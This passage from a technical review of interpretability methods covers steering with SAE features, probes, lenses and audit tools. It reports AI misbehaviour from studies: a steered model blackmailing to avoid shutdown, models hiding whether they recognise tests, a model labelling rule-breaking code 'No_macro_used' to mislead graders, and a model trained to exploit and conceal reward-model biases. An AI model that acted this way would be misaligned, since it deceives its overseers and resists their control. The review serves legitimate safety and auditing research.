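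They had also filtered the features by output score, but skipping this made only a modest difference. A feature that reliably matches a human label therefore seems fairly likely to steer towards it, which is more encouraging than Arad and colleagues' finding that inputs are a poor guide to steering. The two results are compatible if the automatic labels in AxBench were bad. But the tags were also easier targets than AxBench's concepts, since prompting did better on them too. Results for the 50 best matches in a large dictionary are also weak evidence about whether an SAE has a usable feature for a particular concept someone needs.

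Correlation with a behaviour is also an incomplete guide to choosing features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking only the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several tasks. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe often steer comparably well, probably because a wide dictionary splits one concept among several features. Including these features can improve the selection.

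Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, also examine which later features a feature feeds. In one example, two features both fire on the word "green" and promote tokens related to green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature feeds later features that deal with web colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

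To find such connections, they calculate how strongly a feature's writing direction feeds each later feature, and give more weight to pairs that are active together on real text. They then tested whether this information helps to predict which feature will steer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer when suppressed. On a scale where 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first and 0.5 is chance, it scored:

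| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual descriptions, the ranking was barely better than chance. The connections helped, but with five candidates, a score of 0.355 still means the right feature ranked between second and third on average. The test also used only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

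The same method picked out one of several desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5, the one whose connections suggested acting on desperation. In a test scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, it normally recognised the test and refused. Strengthening the chosen feature made the model blackmail, but strengthening the other candidates, which seemed to concern talk about desperation, did not.

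Using neurons for steering avoids the need for a dictionary. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on the texts that activate them, their automatic descriptions and what the J-lens shows they add to the residual stream. Steering with the neurons' writing vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

### Layer and positions

The best layer depends on the method. In AxBench, the difference between class averages scored much higher at the earlier of the two layers in both models, with 0.297 against 0.178 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.322 against 0.158 on Gemma 2 9B. An early edit leaves more layers to incorporate the concept into a sensible answer. Lens edits and SAE features with high output scores are more effective in later layers, where the activation is closer to the choice of the next word.

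Comparing layers also requires knowing the edit distance. When Bhalla and colleagues held α constant on GPT-2 small, the edit's size relative to the activation varied by layer, so part of the apparent advantage of late layers could be due to edit size. With a much larger α, the lenses and steering vectors succeeded almost every time at every layer, but this doesn't show that the text was still readable.

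Most of these experiments edit every token position, including each new token as the model writes it. An edit at a single position can affect later ones only through attention, so it works better for a question about one word than for changing the topic of a whole reply. To make a steering vector, Bhalla and colleagues first used an earlier method that compares activations at the last token only. Averaging over all tokens worked much better, because a mention of coffee can come anywhere in a sentence.

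### Strength

In AxBench, stronger edits made every method's replies less relevant to the instruction. The concept rating mostly kept rising with strength at later layers, but at earlier layers it rose and then fell, because a badly damaged model no longer expresses the concept either. The best strength is therefore a compromise between relevance and the concept rating, and it differs between concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature and used repeated cross-validation, which chooses the strength on some replies and scores it on others. Without such a split, the reported score would be partly luck, because it would be the best of 20 tries.

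Changing the strength of a steering vector can change which behaviour it produces, not just how strongly that behaviour appears. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. One is a negative tone, and the others are unrelated to it. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards a third task when added together.

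These vectors came from a deliberate search, so they don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way. Hewitt replies that vectors from SAEs or class averages are no more natural, and that trained vectors usually steer better. Even if one disagrees, his result means that success at one strength does not guarantee the same effect at another, so each strength needs its own test.

### Prompting as the baseline

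Prompting needs no access to the activations, no training and no search for a feature, so there has to be some other reason to use an edit that does worse. Jørgensen and Hansen find the comparison somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions but not to cope with edited activations. Fairness doesn't matter, though, to someone who only wants a reply about baseball.

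More recent edits have caught up with prompting on some tasks. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the activations. The edit scored higher than prompting on two parts of AxBench, at layer 20 of each Gemma model. The replies scored higher because they expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. In a separate test, adding activation steering to a prompt made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, but made some models less coherent.

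*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds one vector at one layer, like the simplest methods, but chooses the vector differently. On AxBench, the method scored 48 to 70 percent higher than the best rival edit but lower than prompting. On tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, it beat prompting in all three models. Prompting may work better for topics, which are easy to name, than for traits such as truthfulness, which a model can fail to show even when it tries to follow the instruction.

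Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and doubt that it will be very useful in products. They see more value in it for research, where making a model talk about baseball is a way to test whether a feature labelled "baseball" is labelled correctly.

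## Checking that the model uses what was read

The edits that test a feature's label can also test whether the model uses a concept that a probe or lens has decoded from its activations. A concept is decodable from an activation if some simple function of the activation predicts the concept on new texts. The model uses the concept at that layer for a given task if changing only the part of the activation that carries the concept changes the output accordingly.

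Suppose the second coordinate of the toy activation (2, 1) is 1 for French texts and 0 for English ones, but later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe with the direction (0, 1) identifies the language perfectly, yet changing the activation to (2, 0) does not change the output. An accurate probe may also rely on a different property from the one it was meant to detect. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for parts of speech that relies on how common each word is.

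There are four checks, from weakest to strongest:

1. Take a control reading, for example with a probe trained on shuffled labels, to see what the method finds when there is nothing to find.
2. Remove the direction from the activation and see whether the output gets worse.
3. Swap the concept for another and see whether the output changes to match.
4. Repeat the edit while blocking the routes by which the original or the new concept could re-enter the activation.

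A control reading doesn't test whether the model uses the information that was read. Removing the information does, but almost any damage can make a model worse. If the model uses the information, swapping it should produce a particular new answer, which random damage would rarely do. Blocking shows whether the edited part of the activation acts directly or through another part. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies control readings, removal and swaps to questions about which of two events causes the other.

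### Amnesic probing

The removal test began with *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. To remove a property, the researchers trained a linear probe for it, projected out the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

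BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
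| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the start and end of phrases far more often than the roughly 59 percent expected from guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting. It could in these tests, but when Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by about 0.6 and 1.1 points more than removing random directions did.

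The large drop in the row for grammatical role is weaker evidence than it appears. The method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 destroys nearly all the information in them. When the word was masked, removing random directions gave exactly the same accuracy as removing the directions for grammatical role. LEACE avoids much of this damage because it removes fewer directions. To hide the start of a phrase, it would need to remove only one, while the repeated projections removed 36.

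A further control gave the hidden labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7 percent for both part-of-speech tasks and for named entities, so the removal had taken out little information beyond the labels. For grammatical role, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 percent.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores edits from 0 to 1 on completeness and selectivity. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the intended property, and selectivity measures how well it preserves other properties. The edit's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is 0. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of about 0.64.

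### A truth probe split into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to find out which part of a probe's direction matters, since removing the whole direction does not show this. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly and had it judge factual statements "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting out the probe's direction changed 18.1 percent of the answers, so the model uses something along that direction.

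They then ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the dot product of each feature's writing direction with the probe's vector. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how sensitive the answer is to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Finally, they ablated 16 features at a time:

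| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score on real text | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the best-aligned features changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. A smaller edit does not explain the weaker effect on answers, because removing the best-aligned features took away more of the activation (13.9 percent of its length, against 5.7 percent). So an edit that strongly affects a probe may have little effect on the model.

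The title overstates this result. The features in the first row were also chosen using the probe, and removing them did nearly as much as removing the whole direction. Their ranking depends on how strongly each feature fires as well as on its direction. A feature with an alignment of 0.2 and a typical value of 10 adds 2 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and a typical value of 1 adds only 0.5. The study is therefore stronger evidence against choosing features by direction alone than against using probes to find them.

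The gap also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In this test, the shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers, and the features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5 percent. It is unclear what the shared features represent. In one run, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a truth signal, but losing features that simply favour the answer "True" would give the same pattern. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

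### A concept's vector split in two

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues went as far as the fourth check. They wanted to know which part of an activation lets Claude name a concept. For each concept, they asked Claude to tell them about it, recorded the activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with a positively weighted sum of 16 J-lens vectors. This J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

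They then returned to the test in which Claude thinks of a sport and names it, with 14 categories such as countries and animals. Each trial swapped the model's choice for an item outside its ten likeliest answers. The table shows how often the new item reached the top five:

| Vectors used for the swap | Success |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
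| Remainder | 5% |

All the edits were rescaled to the same length. The J-lens part has 6.5 percent of the original vector's variance and so about a quarter of its length, so rescaling made this part nearly four times as large relative to the remainder as it was originally. The experiment shows that the J-lens part has far more effect for its size than the remainder, but it does not measure how much each part contributes at its original size. The test also suits the J-lens because its vectors come from effects on the model's output.

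Even the remainder's 5 percent might depend on the J-lens directions, because later layers could recognise the concept from the remainder and write it back along them. To block this route, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the relevant J-lens amounts to their values from an unedited run, at every layer and position. In the notation used earlier for swaps, with c₀ for the unedited amounts, a clamp of this kind is

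x′ = x + V(c₀ − V⁺x)

Suppose the only J-lens vector is (1, 0) and its unedited amount is 2. If an earlier edit leads to the activation (3.5, 4), the clamp resets the first coordinate from 3.5 to 2, giving (2, 4). With the clamp in place, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

A second experiment used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, so the swapped concept was not the answer itself. The concept vectors came from prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways. The J-lens part held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and swapping it produced the matching new answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder produced that answer 28 percent of the time, or 6 percent with the clamp. The remainder carries information the model can use, but that information acts mostly through the J-lens directions. The clamp may exaggerate this dependence because it keeps the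 original concept at its usual strength, which competes with the new one.

The same direction can matter for one task and not for another. After a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the model had to do next. When the model had to name a famous author, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The information about the language must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the activations of the passage itself, since the swap covered only the question.

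A test on line lengths avoids this gap by editing every position. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the model's stated line length from 46 to 65 characters, but did not change where it broke the lines of its own text. So a swap that leaves a task unchanged shows that the task does not depend on that direction, but the model may still use the concept in another form.

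### When an edit seems to do nothing

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found two models whose concepts were about equally readable but which reacted differently to an edit. They asked models questions such as what the capital is of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, then had three scripted participants all give the same wrong answer. When a model gave in, as some did, the J-lens still ranked the original intermediate concept, here Spain, among its top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated control concept. The difference was 22 percentage points in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma-4-E4B.

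Adding the original concept's J-lens direction restored the right answer in 19 percent of cases in the Qwen model, compared with 9 percent for a control concept. In the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it did so in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the control. In Gemma, it worked in at most 4 percent of cases, no better than the control. The editing method itself worked in all the models, since adding the answer's own direction restored the answer in 66 to 98 percent of cases. Ni and Zou do not conclude that Gemma ignores the concept, because they edited only one direction at one position and Gemma may use the concept in a way this edit misses. The Qwen results are also tentative, since Ni and Zou picked the best edit strength after seeing the outcomes.

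A removal can also seem harmless because the rest of the model makes up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this finding to single attention heads and ordinary training text, and describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

Normalisation alone can produce some of this compensation. RMSNorm turns the toy activation (2, 1) into (1.26, 0.63), which gives token C a score of 1.90. If we set the second coordinate to zero, RMSNorm turns (2, 0) into (1.41, 0). C's score then falls only to 1.41, whereas it would fall to 1.26 if the normalised first coordinate stayed the same.

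Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a more general explanation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect. They varied the signal λ from these neurons between 1, its normal value, and −1, its value for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component to the right answer then followed a straight line:

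contribution = a + γλ

If a is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 when the signal is normal and 1 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule throughout, though someone who compared only these two cases might think that a backup had switched on. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their links to words about truth, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

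Such counterweights make a removal hard to interpret. If a direction adds 4 to an answer's score and a counterweight takes away half of that, removing the direction lowers the score by only 2. That drop is the correct net effect on behaviour, but it understates the direction's own contribution.

### Edits that activate a dormant pathway

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden numbers:

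h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

In normal runs, x affects the output only through the third number. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we copy the activation's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that ignores the third number, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, but the edit works through the second number, which the network never normally uses.

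They suggest splitting the direction into a part that the next matrix ignores and a part that it passes on. If the second part does little alone, the edit has probably activated a dormant pathway. They tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store, John hands over a bottle of milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. The edits were meant to reverse the order of the two names in the model's representation, so that it would answer "John" instead of "Mary":

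| What they copied from the other sentence | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that the next matrix passes on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A loss above 100 percent means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average. One direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than the whole MLP activation that contains it, which is hard to explain if the model normally stores the order of the names there.

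In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects the right direction in the toy network. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But if we rescale the vector to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction then also passes the test, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

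Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard an edit that changes 4 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, not as a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so three shifts of that size could change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that a second experiment, on factual knowledge, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that changes most answers. Makelov and colleagues consider edits there less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for most of the methods in this report.

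Researchers have since tried to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that an edited activation outside the normal range can be harmless, but can also switch on hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds artificial pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect when the models run on the benchmark's prompts. Because the researchers know which edits use the pathways, they can score methods for detecting them. The paper also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. A direction found by searching for the desired effect therefore needs more checking than one found by other means.

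### When the concept is also a word

Many of these edits use vectors tied to words, so they also change how likely the model is to write those words. Gurnee and colleagues report that in some safety tests the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and that removing such representations could bring out harmful behaviour. The edit may have stopped the model from recognising the test, but it would also make the model less likely to write "this looks fake" in its reasoning, and what it writes there affects how it acts. One could control for this by banning those words from the output without editing any activations. If the behaviour changed just as much, the effect of the edit would be weak evidence about what the model had recognised internally.

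The problem is smaller when the model can write very little. In another of their experiments, the model had to repeat or switch an earlier choice between A and B, and could answer with only one character. Swapping the vectors for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both directions, even though it could not write either word in its answer.

A word's vector might contain some of the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6, but perhaps only because the vector for "ant" overlaps with the one for "6". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. Across questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

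## Choosing a method for detection and for audits

Detection requires a method that can measure a known concept with little compute. A security team that wants to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, knows what to look for but has to check every conversation. An auditor who sees a model answer an English message in Russian can spend an hour on one transcript, but needs a tool that can find concepts nobody listed, because the auditor doesn't know which concept to look for.

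The studies described earlier give a rough idea of the costs, though they used different models:

| Tool | What it needs | Example of training cost | Cost of reading one activation | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples | Small, once the examples exist | One dot product | Detecting a known concept |
| SAE | Many activations, then names for the features | About 12 A100-hours for one dictionary | One dot product per feature | Searching for unlisted concepts |
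| J-lens | A few unlabelled texts | At most 9 B200-hours for a 27B model | Two matrix multiplications | A quick first look at a transcript |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers | 10 H100-hours for an 8B model | One short generated answer | Asking a specific question |
| NLA | Sample summaries, then reinforcement learning | 576 H100-hours for a 27B model | About 500 generated tokens | Open-ended investigation |

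Running a single SAE feature can take as little compute as running a probe, because a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can calculate one feature without the others. A TopK encoder has to calculate every feature's score to find the k highest.

### SAE features as detectors

To build a classifier on an SAE, one encodes the activation and fits weights to a few of the features. There was good reason to expect such a classifier to beat an ordinary probe on new data, because the probe can put weight on any accidental pattern in its training examples, whereas a person can read the labels of five SAE features and drop one that looks irrelevant.

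Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, made this prediction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prediction was largely false, and that SAEs did similarly poorly at unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of a topic. The team had already announced its shift away from SAE research in the post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

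One likely reason is that an encoder can lose information from the activation but cannot add any. With the three-vector dictionary from the earlier toy example, an SAE that keeps only the highest score encodes both (2, 1) and (1, 2) as 2.12 units of the third feature. No classifier on the features can tell these two activations apart, but a probe on the activations with the direction (1, −1) gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Feature absorption causes similar losses.

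In AxBench, single SAE features detected concepts almost as well as linear probes, but only when they were chosen using labelled examples, and those examples would have been enough to train a probe.

The DeepMind team still considers SAEs useful for discovery. This is reasonable, because a probe cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. It is therefore sensible to find a concept with an SAE first, then collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it.

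### Detecting an unspoken suspicion of a test

Some concepts are hard to detect because nobody can label examples of them with confidence. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers have another model search its written reasoning for remarks about tests.

A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are an unreliable guide to whether it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

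Checking a detector requires knowing which prompts the model suspected were tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal its suspicion with the symbol §. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested, then trained it not to mention the subject in its reasoning.

How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told about its situation. On one set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5 percent of answers to 94 percent when the system prompt announced an evaluation. When the prompt told the model that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset tested.

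The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They built all the tools on the original Qwen model, which had never learned the code. The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) just before the model began its reasoning. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Prompts | Best probe | J-lens with Anthropic's word list | J-lens with longer word lists | Activation oracle |
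|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No tool worked on all four datasets, and the medians make the tools look better than they are. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any tool in the table. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.53 for the probe, 0.52 and 0.66 for the J-lens, and 0.56 for the oracle. The medians are also inflated because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of ten probes, the best of 22 J-lens readouts and the best of 18 oracle readouts on the same datasets. With the oracle's training switched off, the best of its 18 readouts still reached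 0.580, so the training added little.

A direction can work for steering and still be a poor detector. One direction, found by contrasting prompts that describe an evaluation with prompts that describe real use, predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485. Yet steering with it raised the symbol's rate on the harmful requests from 5 to 41 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered the rate on WildChat from 15 to 1 percent.

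The symbol is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarks on exam-like questions, but not on those where it remarks on the user's intentions. An accurate probe for suspicion about a user's motives could therefore score badly against this label. The study covers only one trained model. Even so, a tool that cannot reliably detect a response to such obvious cues is unlikely to do well on subtler ones.

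### Agreement between tools, and the cost of rarity

A similar J-lens detector did much better in Anthropic's own tests. Its score is the average log-probability that the lens gives "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an AUC of 0.853 for this score on audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. But the labels were based on whether an NLA's description of the activation mentioned a test, so the AUC measures agreement between two tools that could make the same mistakes.

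The J-lens score would be hard to use as an alarm because the NLA flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions in those transcripts. At an AUC of 0.85, a threshold that catches three quarters of the flagged positions will typically also catch about a fifth of the others. Here it would produce about 150 hits and 19,000 false alarms.

Results from the J-lens and NLAs are more convincing when they compare two conditions, because a steady rate of false alarms then largely cancels out. When Gurnee and colleagues used test prompts that Claude had rewritten to read like real requests, the J-lens score fell on all eleven sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA readings of evaluation awareness also stayed level or fell on all eleven, though several differences were within noise.

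They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this rule, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's output never mentioned a test. The rule is sensitive to small error rates. If one description in a thousand mentions a test by mistake, about 5 percent of transcripts will count as aware. The rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

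The NLA also missed cases. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it outright. The 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned the test, and even the descriptions of tokens near that passage did not mention a test. An NLA reading of 20 percent therefore does not mean that the model suspected a test 20 percent of the time.

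### What NLAs found in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

A tool that suggests one good explanation can be useful in an audit even if many of its readings are wrong, because the auditor can check the explanation separately. The clearest example from the audit of Opus 4.6 is an early version that answered English messages in Russian and other languages. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the NLA's descriptions named the right language in advance and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned drinking vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

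The model seemed to have learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is strong support for the hypothesis because it does not depend on interpreting activations.

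A second finding helped distinguish a mistake from a plan to deceive. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to mislead anyone. They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The graphs also showed the model computing the answer in advance and relying on it more than on the tool's result.

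Auditors using NLAs found a more troubling case in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLAs described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model's output contained no such reasoning.

### Testing a reading by editing the description

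An NLA can also turn a hypothesis into an edit, because its reconstructor maps text back to activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues change a few words in a description z to get z′, and reconstruct both. With Δ for the difference between the two reconstructions, the edit is

x′ = x + α‖x‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

They tried this on a prompt that asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the token that closes the formula, changed them to describe even numbers as penalised, and steered at that token alone. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector. The edit changed the description of the reward, not of the number to write, so the effect is hard to explain as a direct boost to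 the answer.

An edit involving a rhyme was less conclusive. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words. At a high enough strength, this worked about half the time, though some of the new lines made little sense. Here the edited description contained the target word, "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

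### Automated investigators

Anthropic also tested whether these tools help an AI agent carry out an audit by itself. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training had included documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 biases of the reward models that score answers during training, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did so.

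The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and had different tools in different runs. It succeeded if it established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, so finding chocolate in the recipes was not enough. The effect of each tool depended on which of the target's training data the agent could search:

| Data the agent could search | Adding an NLA | Adding an SAE |
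|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed agents to find the cause | No reliable benefit |
| First-stage data, including the documents about the study | No benefit, because searching was enough | No reliable benefit |
| All training data | Raised the success rate | No reliable benefit |

In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects this behavior to the other biases. This weakens the claim that SAEs suit discovery, because the agent needed to discover the concept that the SAE lacked.

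However, the comparison partly favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about the study. The SAE learned its features from general text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agents in an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The choice of layer mattered too, since NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of biases the agents found.

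The J-lens also detected this hidden motive. Gurnee and colleagues used it to read the activations at the start of the reply and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even on unrelated prompts such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden motive, and the logit lens showed neither word in the target model. An auditor would still have to notice two suggestive words among many ordinary ones.

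In a separate benchmark, Gurnee and colleagues gave an investigator based on Opus 4.6 six transcripts and 18 claims to check. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence. With the J-lens, the investigator did about as well as with an NLA on four of the transcripts, and overall somewhat better than with an SAE. On the other two transcripts, the NLA was well ahead:

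| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Even number given for a reward | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| English message answered in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

One claim about the Russian reply was that the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian tokens that early, so the investigator rejected the claim. But the official answers came from the earlier NLA study, so an NLA was almost certain to do well, and the benchmark cannot show which tool was right when they disagreed. The benchmark is better evidence that the J-lens, which needs much less compute, can often lead an investigator to the same conclusion.

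An auditor can start with individual neurons, which don't require training a lens or a translator. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, and found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also used neurons to study models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

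### Raising a hypothesis and confirming it

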